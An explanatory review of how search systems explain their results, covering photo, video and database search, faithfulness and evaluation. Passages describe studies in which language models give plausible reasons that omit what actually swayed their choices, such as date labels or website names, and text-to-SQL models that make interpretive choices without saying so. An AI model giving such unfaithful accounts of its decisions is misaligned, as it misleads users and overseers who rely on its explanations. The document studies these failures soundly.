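# Natural-language explanations of how automated search systems produce their results

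## What does a search system do, and what can it explain?

A search system takes a request and returns items from a collection, such as photographs from an album, rows from a database or pages from the web. Many also show an explanation, which is a statement about how or why the system produced a result. A photo search may name the objects it detected, a database tool may restate the query it ran, and a web assistant may cite the pages behind its answer. Interest in these explanations grew as search systems moved to machine learning. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* that the models that improved search results are also more opaque than earlier, simpler methods, and that professional searchers in law, medicine, journalism or patents need to know where results come from.

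### One search in five steps

*PhotoScout* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a photo search tool of the same name. The paper's example is a photographer who has hundreds of wedding pictures and wants those in which the bride, Alice, stands next to the groom, Bob, and holds flowers.

PhotoScout starts by interpreting the request. The photographer types "Alice next to Bob holding flowers", and PhotoScout passes the sentence to a language model, a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The model translates the sentence into a structured query, an exact instruction in a formal language that a computer can run. (PhotoScout used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, and requested 20 translations to raise the chance that one was right.) PhotoScout leaves a gap wherever a translation contains a term outside its query language. "Alice"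 becomes a gap because the vision software has no name for her face, and "holding" does because the query language has spatial relations such as "above" and "next to" but no term for holding.

The photographer fills the first gap by tagging Alice's face, and helps with the second by marking a few photos as right or wrong. PhotoScout then tries each possible relation, discards those that contradict the marked photos and keeps the simplest query that remains. "Next to" fails because Alice is also next to flowers in a photo marked wrong, where the flowers are in Bob's buttonhole. "Above" fits the marked photos, so the tool searches for photos in which Alice's face is above some flowers. It could tell the photographer about this substitution. If it did not, the substitution would be a silent choice, a decision about an ambiguous request that the system makes without telling the user. Text search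 has the same problem. In *EXS*, Singh and Anand (2018) give the example of a search for "jaguar" whose top results are all about the animal.

Next the system has to find candidates. PhotoScout considers every photo in the album, but it depends on a detector, a model that detects objects, faces or properties in an image, usually with a confidence score. If the detector misses Alice's face in a photo, a search for Alice won't find that photo. On the web the candidates come from an index. Google tells website owners that its index is incomplete because its crawler skips pages that owners have blocked or that require a login, and because it picks one page to represent each group of similar pages. A system could report what it searched and what it detected. Without that report, a user who gets no results cannot tell whether the thing does not exist or the system missed it.

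Scoring comes third. Most search systems compute a number for each result, whereas PhotoScout's query is either true or false of each photo. For documents, a model called a ranker scores the candidate results and puts them in order. Anand and colleagues show a ranking for the query "can you do yoga from a chair" in which the top five scores range from 9.37 down to 9.29. A buying guide to ball chairs is fourth with 9.31, tied with a page on seated twists and just ahead of a page on chair yoga for older people. A user who sees only the order can't tell how close the scores are.

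The reasons behind a score can matter more than its size. Google says its relevance judgements use hundreds of factors, including location, language and device, so "bicycle repair shops" brings different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Users' own theories include popularity and commercial interests, according to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026). Some factors affect results even though nobody chose them. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models search the web and select products, hotels and scholarly papers. When the researchers took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped the website names, every model in every domain selected an item more often when it carried the name of a site the model tended to prefer. The difference ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points. In the unaltered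 searches, an item that met one requirement fewer than another was still selected about two thirds of the time if it came from a preferred site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. When the sites were reversed, it was almost never selected. A shopper who does not know this will read the selection as a judgement about the products.

The fourth step is ordering or filtering. PhotoScout drops every photo for which the query is false. The comparison tool in the same study uses a model to score how similar each photo is to a text, and keeps every photo above a threshold. Document search usually sorts by score and shows the top of the list. Often a reranker, which is slower and more accurate, first reorders the best candidates from the initial search. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (2025) traces how language models have recently come to be used for reranking.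 With any of these methods, the system has a record of which condition excluded an item or how far below the cutoff it fell. The photographer who notices a missing picture would want this information, since an unrecognised face and a bouquet held too high need different fixes. Users may also need to be told which end of the results is the best match. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people use a chatbot for finding laptops, and two of them were unsure how to read the row of results, where the leftmost laptop was the best match.

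Last, the system presents what it found. PhotoScout displays the photos with a sentence saying that these are the images where Alice's face is directly above flowers. A language model writes that sentence from the structured query. Many web assistants present a written answer instead. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which one model rewrites the user's question into better search queries, a retriever fetches documents, and a language model writes the answer from the question and the documents. The system can show the reader both the rewritten queries and the fetched documents. Without them, the reader cannot tell which statements are based on a document and which on the model's training, and even a citation does not establish whether the cited page influenced the sentence next to it.

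### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and an explanation can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the result, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader.

Suppose PhotoScout returns a photo in which the bouquet lies on a table in front of Alice. The caption "Alice is holding flowers" would be plausible, especially at thumbnail size, and it would be false as an account of the search, because nothing in the system checks for holding. The tool could instead print the part of its query that concerns the flowers:

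∃x.∃y. HasType(x, Alice) ∧ HasType(y, Flowers) ∧ HasRelation(x, y, Above)

This represents the query exactly, but is useless to most photographers. The sentence about a face directly above flowers gives the same information in a form they can use.

Both failures occur in practice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. One text was labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then the labels were swapped. On pairs of creative texts, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the date. On factual answers, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Two models cited the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons on factual answers, but hardly ever on creative texts. All six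 models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The result still shows that a reason can read well and leave out something that changed the verdict.

The laptop chatbot's explanation was faithful but useless. Its ranker subtracts penalties for each way in which a laptop falls short of the request, and a "Why this ranking?" button opened a table of the exact penalty values. Schott and colleagues rated this the most severe problem in their study. One participant asked "why is the price penalty given as 34%?", and another objected that higher numbers meant worse matches. The study had seven participants, enough to identify the problem but too few to show how common it is. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma in which focusing on either faithfulness or usefulness alone tends to produce explanations that do poorly on the other.

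Faithfulness is also harder to check than plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Users performing better with an explanation does not prove it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the output when the highlights looked sensible and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresented the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be faithful in every case, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

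The check is harder for some steps than for others. Anyone who can read PhotoScout's query can compare it with the sentence that describes it, but no one can read the neural network that recognised Alice's face, or one that scored a web page, in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers test explanations of such models indirectly, and that these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanation.

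### Three questions a user may ask

Users may ask at least three questions about a page of results: what the system did, why a particular result is there, and whether that result is right. Singh and Anand built the search engine EXS to explain what intent the ranker attached to a query, why it counted a document as relevant, and why it placed one document above another. The first explanation concerns what the system did, and the other two concern why a result is there. None of these explanations establishes whether the result is right, because "relevant" in EXS means relevant according to the ranker.

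Teufel's *Lecture 5*, from a Cambridge course on information retrieval, gives an example of a document that matches a query but isn't relevant. Someone wants to know whether red wine reduces the risk of heart attacks more than white wine does, and types "red wine white wine heart attack". One document contains the sentence "At the heart of his speech was an attack on the wine industry lobby" and goes on to discuss the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. The document matches the query very well, and a list of the matching words would faithfully and fully explain why the system returned it. But the document is irrelevant, because relevance depends on what the person needed to know, not on the words they typed.

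Researchers use precision and recall to measure how correct a set of results is. The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) defines precision as the share of returned items that are relevant, and recall as the share of all relevant items that the system returned. For example, an album has ten photos, five of which show Alice holding flowers. A query for a face above flowers returns six photos. Four are correct, and in the other two the flowers are below her face but not in her hands. The system missed the fifth correct photo because the detector did not recognise Alice in profile.

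- Precision = 4/6 ≈ 0.67
- Recall = 4/5 = 0.80
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An ordinary average would reward a tool for returning everything. A tool that returned all ten photos would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Its average would be 0.75, slightly above the real query's 0.73, but its F1 would be only 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, is even worse for large collections because almost everything in them is irrelevant to any given request. A search engine that always returned nothing would score close to 100%.

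Barnaby and colleagues expect even a correct query to produce the two kinds of error seen in this small album, because the query language can only approximate a concept such as holding and the detector makes mistakes. In their study, 25 people searched real albums with PhotoScout and with the similarity-based tool. Before any correction by hand, the average F1 was 0.76 for PhotoScout and 0.45 for the other tool. Users can spot the wrong photos on the screen at a glance, but they can't see the missing photo, and nothing in a sentence about faces above flowers indicates that it exists. Missing results matter more to a paralegal who has to find every document in a case than to someone browsing the web who wants a good first page.

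### What makes an explanation good

An explanation can be judged by how well it matches the system. For models whose workings are hidden, Anand and colleagues describe a common test that uses the explanation to predict the model's decisions and counts how often the predictions are correct. An explanation can also be judged by what the reader learns. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines information as an explanation only if it contributes to a particular person's understanding of something in a particular context. By that definition, the penalty table would be an explanation for the chatbot's engineers but not for several of its users. A third standard is whether people can act on what they read, for instance by rewording a request or rejecting a wrong result.

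An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better human understanding, and that explanations should be judged by the decisions they improve. The case for this is good when only the decision matters, but weaker when someone wants to repair the search, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights would help a user spot a wrong answer but mislead anyone looking for its cause. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of the three tests. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with actionable ones, but those given actionable explanations performed better at the task.

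## How does an image search system describe what it detected and what it searched for?

PhotoScout restates the query in a sentence shown with the results, and text labels on each photo name what the detector found there.

### From a request to a query

PhotoScout gives GPT-3.5 Turbo a set of sample requests with their translations. For the request "Alice is holding flowers", the model may return this:

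∃x.∃y. HasType(x, Alice) ∧ HasType(y, Flowers) ∧ HasRelation(x, y, Holding)

In words, the photo contains an object x and an object y, x is Alice, y is flowers, and x is holding y. PhotoScout's detector, Amazon's Rekognition software, can detect flowers, but "Alice" and "Holding" become gaps:

∃x.∃y. HasType(x, □₁) ∧ HasType(y, Flowers) ∧ HasRelation(x, y, □₂)

At this point, before returning any results, the system displays its first explanation, "I don't know the terms 'Alice' and 'Holding'", and prompts the user for tags or example photos. Rekognition can match a face across photos, so the user only needs to tag Alice once for the system to identify her throughout the album.

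The photographer cannot fill the second gap with a tag, because holding is a relation between two objects and there is nothing to click on. PhotoScout fills the gap using the photos that the photographer marks as right or wrong, and "Above" replaces "Holding" in the completed query.

PhotoScout can also fail at the start of the process. One user typed "solo images of anna", and the tool could not parse any of GPT's translations as a query. When this happens, it shows no photos and prompts the user to change the request.

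### What the sentence discloses

The photographer can learn from the sentence about a face directly above flowers that the system replaced "holding" with a spatial relation, and can predict which photos the search will get wrong.

The sentence does not show that "above" replaced "holding", though, so the photographer has to remember the request and compare it with the sentence to notice the change. PhotoScout has already recorded which word it didn't recognize, so it could write "I looked for flowers below Alice's face, because I cannot detect holding".

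The wording also adds "directly", which corresponds to nothing in the query. Fixed translation rules would avoid such additions. Small paraphrasing errors are easy to make and hard to spot. Barnaby and colleagues make one themselves when they explain that "Above" fits the example photos because Alice's face is below the flowers.

### What the labels add

PhotoScout draws a box around each object that the detector found and labels it in words. The labels appear when the user opens a photo and moves the pointer over it. In the paper's example, the label on Alice's face describes her as smiling and between 31 and 41 years old. The label may accurately report the detector's output even if that age range is wrong.

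The sentence states the rule that PhotoScout applied to every photo, and the labels show what it detected in a particular photo. A user needs both to understand why a photo is missing from the results. But the labels take more effort to read because the user has to open a photo to see them, and must first think of a missing photo and find it in the album.

### The user study

Nearly all of the 25 people in Barnaby and colleagues' study were aged 18 to 24. Each did four search tasks, two with PhotoScout and two with the similarity-based tool, which used OpenAI's CLIP model. Two tasks used 420 photos from a music festival and two used 352 photos from a wedding. Participants had five minutes for each task and could add and remove photos by hand before saving their results. The table shows the average F1 scores.

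| Task | PhotoScout, before manual edits | CLIP tool, before | PhotoScout, after manual edits | CLIP tool, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar and microphone | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| No people | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Bride left of groom | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Bride without groom | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

Before manual edits, the difference between the tools was statistically significant in every task. After manual edits, it was significant in only two, "guitar and microphone" and "no people". The paper gives PhotoScout an overall score of 0.82 after edits, but the four rows average 0.77 for PhotoScout and 0.62 for the CLIP tool. The paper's headline improvement of 34% seems to come from the 0.82, while the rows give an improvement of about 23%.

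Manual editing changed the PhotoScout scores by at most 0.02. Participants added or removed about five photos per task with PhotoScout, compared with about 28 with the CLIP tool. They may have been satisfied with the results or short of time, or they may have removed a few wrong photos without finding the missing ones.

In the interviews, only 2 of the 25 participants said they found the explanations useful. Many had not noticed them, although the tutorial had pointed them out. Barnaby and colleagues conclude that the explanations had little to do with people's confidence in the results, which was higher with PhotoScout (3.8 out of 5) than with the CLIP tool (2.6). The study can't show what effect the explanations had, because everyone who used PhotoScout had them. PhotoScout also differed from the CLIP tool in its tags, example photos and logical queries, any of which could account for the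 better scores.

The tasks may also have left too little for the sentence to explain. None of them depended on a word like "holding", for which PhotoScout had to find a substitute. The request "guitar and microphone" was ambiguous, since it could mean photos with both objects or with either. A sentence could have shown participants which reading PhotoScout had chosen, but marking one photo with only a guitar as wrong resolved the ambiguity just as quickly. Harder requests might have made the sentence more useful. Several participants saw potential in a different kind of explanation, which would mark the parts of each photo that matched or failed to match the query.

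### How a true sentence can hide a missed face

In the task about the bride to the left of the groom, several participants chose as an example a photo of the couple dancing that showed only the back of the bride's head. The participants knew from the context who she was, but the detector did not recognise her. PhotoScout therefore couldn't find a query that both matched the request and was true of this photo. The tool asked participants to change their query, but many added more examples instead, which did not help as long as the dancing photo was still among them.

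Here the failure was at least visible, because the search stopped working. A similar photo elsewhere in the album would have been left out of the results without any sign, even if the sentence described the query accurately. The sentence describes the conditions of the query, not how well the detector can check them, so it would be the same whether the detector had recognised the bride in every photo or in only half of them.

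PhotoScout makes this worse by describing its results in the flower example as "all images that contain Alice and flowers", when the query selects the images in which the detector matched a face to the tag. A better explanation would give the number of photos in which the tool recognised Alice and the number with people it could not identify.

The labels can reveal such a miss, because a user who opens the dancing photo will see that no face is labelled as the bride's. Eight of the 25 participants mentioned objects that PhotoScout should have detected but didn't. One of them said that knowing about the misclassified face lowered their confidence, which is reasonable because the detector was in fact weak.

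### Lists of concepts in video search

Written descriptions matter more in video search than in image search, because people can't easily take in a page of videos at a glance. *EventNet* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2015) uses 4,490 classifiers, each of which scores a video for one concept, such as "dog". To describe a video, it runs the classifiers on a sample of frames, averages the scores and lists the five highest-scoring concepts. The paper gives a few examples of these lists but does not test their accuracy.

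A list of the five strongest concepts in a video describes the video but does not explain its rank. EventNet finds the two events in its library whose names are closest in meaning to the query. It then selects 15 relevant concepts and ranks the videos by their average score on them. A video's five strongest concepts may not be among those 15, so an explanation of the ranking would have to list the 15 concepts and the video's score on each.

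Showing the matched events would also help, since some of the matches were wrong. "Landing a fish" matched "landing a plane" and "cook fish", and "wedding shower" matched "take a shower". When users could first choose a broad category such as sports, "landing a fish" matched "fishing". However, mean average precision, which is high when the correct videos are near the top of the rankings, rose only slightly, from 8.86% to 8.99% on one collection and from 35.58% to 36.07% on another.

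The words in these lists are also less precise than they look. An earlier project, *Building A Large Concept Bank for Representing Events in Video* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2014), took its concepts from users' tags on Flickr photos and trained separate detectors for the same word in connection with different events. EventNet also trains separate detectors, so "dog" under "feed a dog" and "dog" under "groom a dog" are two classifiers. It treats every sampled frame of a video tagged with a word as an example of that word, including frames in which the thing does not appear. "Dog" in a list therefore means that the video resembles other videos with that tag.

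Search systems relied less on concept lists once embeddings proved better at finding videos. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, an image or a video, so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. CLIP works this way. In *Interpretable Embedding for Ad-Hoc Video Search*, Wu and Ngo (2020) explain that when a result is wrong, the user has no explicit way to identify the mismatch, because the numbers in an embedding have no names. A system that matches concepts can list the ones that the query and the video share.

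Wu and Ngo's solution was to train a second network that translates a video's embedding into probabilities for 11,147 words. The system can then rank videos by a combined score:

combined score = (1 − θ) × embedding score + θ × concept score

The number θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the concepts count. The words explain only the second part of the sum. If θ is small, a video may rank first because of numbers that no one can interpret, even though the list beside it shows a few sensible words.

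The lists could also be contradictory. Wu, Ngo and colleagues found in *(Un)likelihood Training for Interpretable Embedding* (2022) that the earlier model gave high probabilities to both "man" and "woman" for the same shot, and to both "indoor" and "outdoor". Men and women often appear together in the training videos, and only some captions mention whether a scene is indoors. They added a penalty for predicting the opposite of a word in the caption, with some leeway because a scene can contain both a long-haired woman and a short-haired man. The new lists were more consistent, and the search results improved. Consistency makes a list more plausible, but it does not show that the words determined which video ranked first. *Improving Interpretable Embeddings for Ad-hoc Video Search* (2024) continues this approach with a concept list for the query as well as for each video, and again combines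 the concept score with an embedding score.

### How much of a ranking can the words account for?

Results from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Complement Dense Semantics*, allow a rough answer for photo search. Their system, GRASP, adds a layer of named concepts to an ordinary embedding. A language model extracts the concepts from photos and their captions, which gives 4,046 objects and relations for one standard collection. For a given photo GRASP might activate "jersey" and "leaning". With one of the two underlying models that the researchers tried, the results on that collection were as follows:

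- With the embedding and the concepts together, the right photo came first for 81% of queries.
- With the embedding alone, it came first for 80%.
- With the concepts alone, it came first for 26%.

An explanation that listed "jersey" and "leaning" could be true and still leave out most of what put the photo first. This is partly by design, since the researchers trained the concepts as a supplement and they count for little in the combined score. But the comparison with an earlier system also points to the difficulty of finding units that are both readable and good at ranking photos. The concepts are readable but ranked photos badly. The earlier system instead used the 30,522 word pieces of a language model's vocabulary, and with these alone it put the right photo first for 79% of queries. However, Kim and colleagues found that it activated meaningless fragments such as "##tu" and "##lan".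 They suggest that the word pieces had stopped standing for words and had begun to work like another embedding.

### Names for a model's internal features

Other recent work looks for features inside the embedding that people could name. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a small number of active features chosen from hundreds or thousands. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) uses such features for search. Each photo gets 16 of 18,432 possible features, and a photo scores highly if it shares rare features with the query image. The system can report exactly how much each shared feature added to the score. But a feature is only a numbered direction in the model's internal space, and someone still has to find words for it. In the full system, these features only select 100 or 200 candidates and an ordinary embedding decides the final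 order, so the features can explain why a photo was a candidate but not why it came first. For photos of birds, reranking 200 candidates raised the share of searches whose first result showed the right species from 47% to 76%.

Researchers have found several ways to name a model's features. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature after the words that activate it most, out of a vocabulary of 98,619. The images that activate a feature mostly fit its name, but they can be of very different kinds. The images that most strongly activate the "dog" and "cat" features include photos, logos and written text, so a user who read "dog" in an explanation could not tell which of these the system had found.

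A feature's name can also be too narrow. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) labels one feature "lure", but the images that activate it most show caught fish and anglers with their equipment, so "fishing" would describe them better. In the paper's user studies, people judged its concepts relevant to an image more often than those of a competing method. This is evidence that the words suit the images, but it doesn't show that the model used them.

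Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a vision-language model to name the features. For each feature, they gave the model five of the CT or MRI images that activated the feature most, along with information about the scan and the patient, and had it describe what the images had in common. They then ran the same model separately on the same images and had it pick the right description from five options. It picked correctly for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, where guessing would give 20. These were the 100 features that seemed most likely to have a single clear meaning. The test also reused the images on which the descriptions were based, so it does not show that a name would fit new images.

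Wesp and colleagues then searched for images using the features' descriptions. For the request "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", a language model selected the features whose descriptions matched. One image model had no feature specific to abdominal CT, so the search used features that mixed CT and MRI, and returned images of the chest. The other image model had three suitable features, and the search returned images of the right part of the body, although matching the patient's age remained a problem. This was a single query, but it shows a good use for named features. A radiologist who saw the selected descriptions could have noticed that none of them meant an abdominal CT, and so had reason to distrust the results before opening them.

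All of this depends on the features being named correctly, and a name may fit the images that activate a feature most strongly only by coincidence. If the spotted birds in a collection tend to sit against the same background, a feature that responds to the background will look like a feature for spots. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested for this with pairs of images that differ in one respect. For example, they used an image generator to change a bird's plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove an umbrella from a street scene. A correctly named feature should switch on when the thing it is named for is added, and switch off when that thing is removed.

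Features that matched human annotations well did not always pass the test on edited images. With one type of sparse autoencoder, larger sets of features matched the annotations of the bird photos better but responded much less to the edits. In everyday scenes, the largest sets also responded less in three of the four types. A search engine that names its features should therefore test them on edited images, because good examples alone are weak evidence.

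### Testing whether the named features mattered

Even a correct name leaves open whether the feature affected the decision. The most direct test comes from image classification, where a model assigns each image to a category. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, built sentences from the labelled neurons of a classifier, a neuron being one of the small units that respond to a pattern in the image. Their method has four steps:

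1. Trace the decision back through the network and select the ten neurons that contributed most.
2. Describe each neuron with a short phrase, based on the training images that activate it most strongly.
3. Record where in the image the neuron was active, such as "bottom-right corner".
4. Have GPT-4 turn this information into a readable text.

For a photo that the classifier labelled "lakeside", the explanation mentions water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways in the bottom-left corner. A caption writer would have left out the volcanoes, which are unusual at a lakeside, but the explanation includes them because they appear in the phrase attached to a neuron that contributed to the decision.

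To test faithfulness, the researchers asked people to read an explanation and then pick up to five neurons from a labelled list. They switched those neurons off and ran the classifier again. If the explanation had identified what mattered, the classifier should change its answer. With the new method's explanations, it did so in 66% of cases, compared with 20% and 19% for two methods that generate text about an image without tracing the classifier's decision through its neurons. The probability of the original category fell by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.06 and 0.07. The new method had some advantage because its texts used the same phrases as the list people chose from. Even so, the gap is large, and a reader who can find the neurons that mattered has learned something true about the classifier.

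The researchers also tested the explanations by having people cover parts of the images. When people covered the parts that the explanation mentioned, up to half of the image's area, the classifier changed its answer in 88% of cases, against 50% and 60% for the comparison methods. When they covered everything else, it changed its answer in 66% of cases. This was better than the comparison methods' 80% and 84%, but it means the explanations usually left out something the classifier needed. *WeNLEX* (2026) automates the covering test for chest X-rays by having a second model find the regions that an explanation mentions. This saves labour, but a faithful explanation will fail the test if the second model covers the wrong region.

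Errors can enter at any of the four steps. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes selects the wrong neurons or describes them incorrectly. Human checkers found invented information in 8% of GPT-4's texts and omissions in 44%, though omissions were to be expected because the researchers had asked for a readable summary. The classifier was small and got only 41% of its test images right. Readers rated how convincing the texts were at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.1 and 2.3 for the other methods, but found the plain captions easier to understand.

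A researcher could run the same test on image search by switching off the features that an explanation names and checking whether the photo falls in the ranking. This is simple with PhotoScout's queries, because deleting the condition about flowers and rerunning the query shows exactly which photos that condition had excluded. In an embedding with named concepts, the concepts may have little effect on the ranking. Kim and colleagues found that removing all of them at once lowered the share of correct first results by only one percentage point.

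## How can the query a system ran be put back into plain language?

Many databases take queries in SQL, a formal language for selecting rows from tables and calculating with them. A text-to-SQL system lets people ask in ordinary language instead. A language model receives the question, the names of the database's tables and columns, and often some documentation, then writes a query for the database to run. Many users cannot read SQL, so they depend on a description of the query to know what the result means.

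People have good reason to check the query, because the database rejects one that breaks the rules of SQL or names a column that doesn't exist, but has no way to check whether the query fits the question. BIRD, a standard set of test questions about databases, includes a question about how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular bank. The query has to link accounts to transactions, so an account with 40 transactions appears in 40 rows. BIRD's official query counts the rows and returns 2,260. Counting each account once gives 55, as Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) show in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*. Both queries run, and neither number looks wrong to someone who doesn't know the data.

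Language models often misread questions and don't reliably notice when they do. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) cites an analysis in which misreadings of the question or of the database's structure made up 36.1% of errors on the BIRD benchmark. It also cites a study in which the best models detected errors of meaning with only 75% accuracy.

### Translating the query with fixed rules

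Researchers were turning SQL into text long before today's language models. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of the field, describes an early system that represented each query as a graph and attached a text template to each connection. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, which instead has a rule for each element of SQL.

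Suppose someone asks which age rating has the most films longer than two hours, and the model writes this query:

```
SELECT rating
FROM film
WHERE length > 120
GROUP BY rating
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 1
```

STEPS splits the query into clauses and translates each keyword, symbol and column name by its rule. It then puts the clauses in the order in which the database carries them out, which differs from the order in which people write them. For this query, the rules give five steps:

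| Part of the query | Translation |
|---|---|
| FROM film | In table film |
| WHERE length > 120 | Keep the records where the length is greater than 120 |
| GROUP BY rating | Group the records based on the rating |
| ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 1 | Sort the records based on the number of records in descending order, and return the first record |
| SELECT rating | Return the rating |

When rules turn a query into plain language, the same query always produces the same description, and every condition that has a rule appears in it. An engineer can check the rules once instead of checking every description.

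But a correct translation can still confuse or mislead. By the fourth step the database is sorting ratings, not films, so "sort the records based on the number of records" makes little sense to someone who doesn't know SQL. English can also be vaguer than the SQL it replaces. STEPS translates COUNT(account_id) as "the number of" followed by the column's name. Most readers would expect the number of accounts in North Bohemia, which is 55, but SQL would count every row that has an account number and return 2,260.

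Some of a query's effects don't correspond to any word in the SQL that could be translated. If two ratings tie for first place, LIMIT 1 keeps one and drops the other. A film with no recorded length never passes the test in the second step. The published rules also don't cover division, so a query about price per day would need a new rule.

Links between tables are also hard to describe, because they rely on matching identification numbers that mean little to most users. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore also shows the intermediate table that each step produces.

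Xu and colleagues wrote a fuller set of rules that also covers formulas, unmatched rows, missing values and ties. They then asked four language models to reconstruct the queries from the resulting descriptions. On 100 BIRD questions, the models got the right result for 96–100% of the descriptions, compared with 49–74% of the original questions. This is good evidence that the descriptions leave out very little. But the researchers used them to build tests, not to inform users, and text this detailed may be too long for most people to read.

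### Letting a language model paraphrase the query

A language model might describe the example query as "the rating with the most films over two hours long", which is correct and much easier to read than the five steps. But such descriptions are not guaranteed to be correct. The model could also write an equally readable sentence with "two hours or longer", which would include films of exactly 120 minutes, or one that leaves out the length condition.

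People make similar slips. STEPS uses a model to turn edited descriptions back into SQL. To vary the wording of the model's training examples, Tian and colleagues used a list of synonyms that wrongly equates "no less than" with "greater than".

Early language models were poor at putting queries back into plain language. In *SQLBench* (2024), ChatGPT judged that its own descriptions matched the original questions in 70.5% of cases, compared with only 8.5% for SQLCoder, a model specialised in writing SQL. Newer models are much better, at least with short statements. Xu and colleagues asked four recent models to write a query and explain how they had interpreted the request. When a model stated its interpretation, the statement matched its query 99–100% of the time, as judged by another language model.

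Longer texts contain more details that a model can omit. For their tests, Xu and colleagues needed three versions of a detailed request that differed in a single phrase. When a model wrote the versions directly, it preserved all the shared requirements in only 32 of 60 drafts, compared with 52 when it worked from a plan that listed them.

The usual automatic scores do little to reveal such errors. In *Semantic Captioning*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and Mitra (2025) gave language models a few solved examples before having them describe SQL queries. Choosing examples similar in structure to the query raised BLEU scores by up to 39% over random examples. BLEU counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, so it hardly distinguishes "over 120 minutes" from "at least 120 minutes".

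Comparing the description with the query is safer. *SQL-Factory* (2025), a system that produces training data, discards model-written questions that don't match the SQL behind them. Xu and colleagues used rule-based code to write an exact description, then had one model rephrase it as a natural request and a second model check for anything missing, added or changed. Two of the four models they tested were about two percentage points less accurate on the natural requests than on the exact descriptions, and the other two were more accurate. A search tool could similarly show everyone a short sentence, with the rule-based description underneath for those who want to check it.

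### Choices that an accurate description does not reveal

A description can be accurate without telling the user that the question had another reasonable meaning. Xu and colleagues give the example of a request for the average rental price per day of films with each age rating. Suppose there are two films, one that costs $6 for two days and one that costs $6 for six days. There are two ways to calculate the average:

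- Average the films' daily prices: ($6/2 + $6/6) / 2 = ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00
- Divide the average price by the average duration: $6 / ((2 + 6) / 2) = $6/4 = $1.50

Each film has equal weight in the $2.00 figure, while each rental day has equal weight in the $1.50 figure. In the study's sample film database, this choice changes how ratings rank by price. Of the three ratings whose figures the paper prints, G has the highest daily price when films are weighted equally (0.668) and the lowest when rental days are (0.597).

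All four models in the study averaged the films' daily prices. A system could faithfully describe this as "the average of each film's price divided by its rental duration", and a user who had never thought of the other calculation would probably not notice that there was a choice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna mentioned the choice, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol did not. Only Sonnet also returned the other figure.

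Such choices have affected published research. Xu and colleagues mention an influential study that found slow growth in countries with high public debt. The study averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a single year in one country could weigh as much as decades in another. Counting each year equally and correcting some data errors raised the growth figure for high-debt countries from -0.1% to 2.2% a year.

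### Testing for silent choices

To find out how often models make silent choices, Xu and colleagues built SpecBridge, a program that generates sets of three requests. In the film set, one request is for the average of each film's daily price, and another is for the average price divided by the average duration. The third, the open request, is only for the "average rental price per day". The three are otherwise the same, so any difference in a model's answers comes from the choice of calculation.

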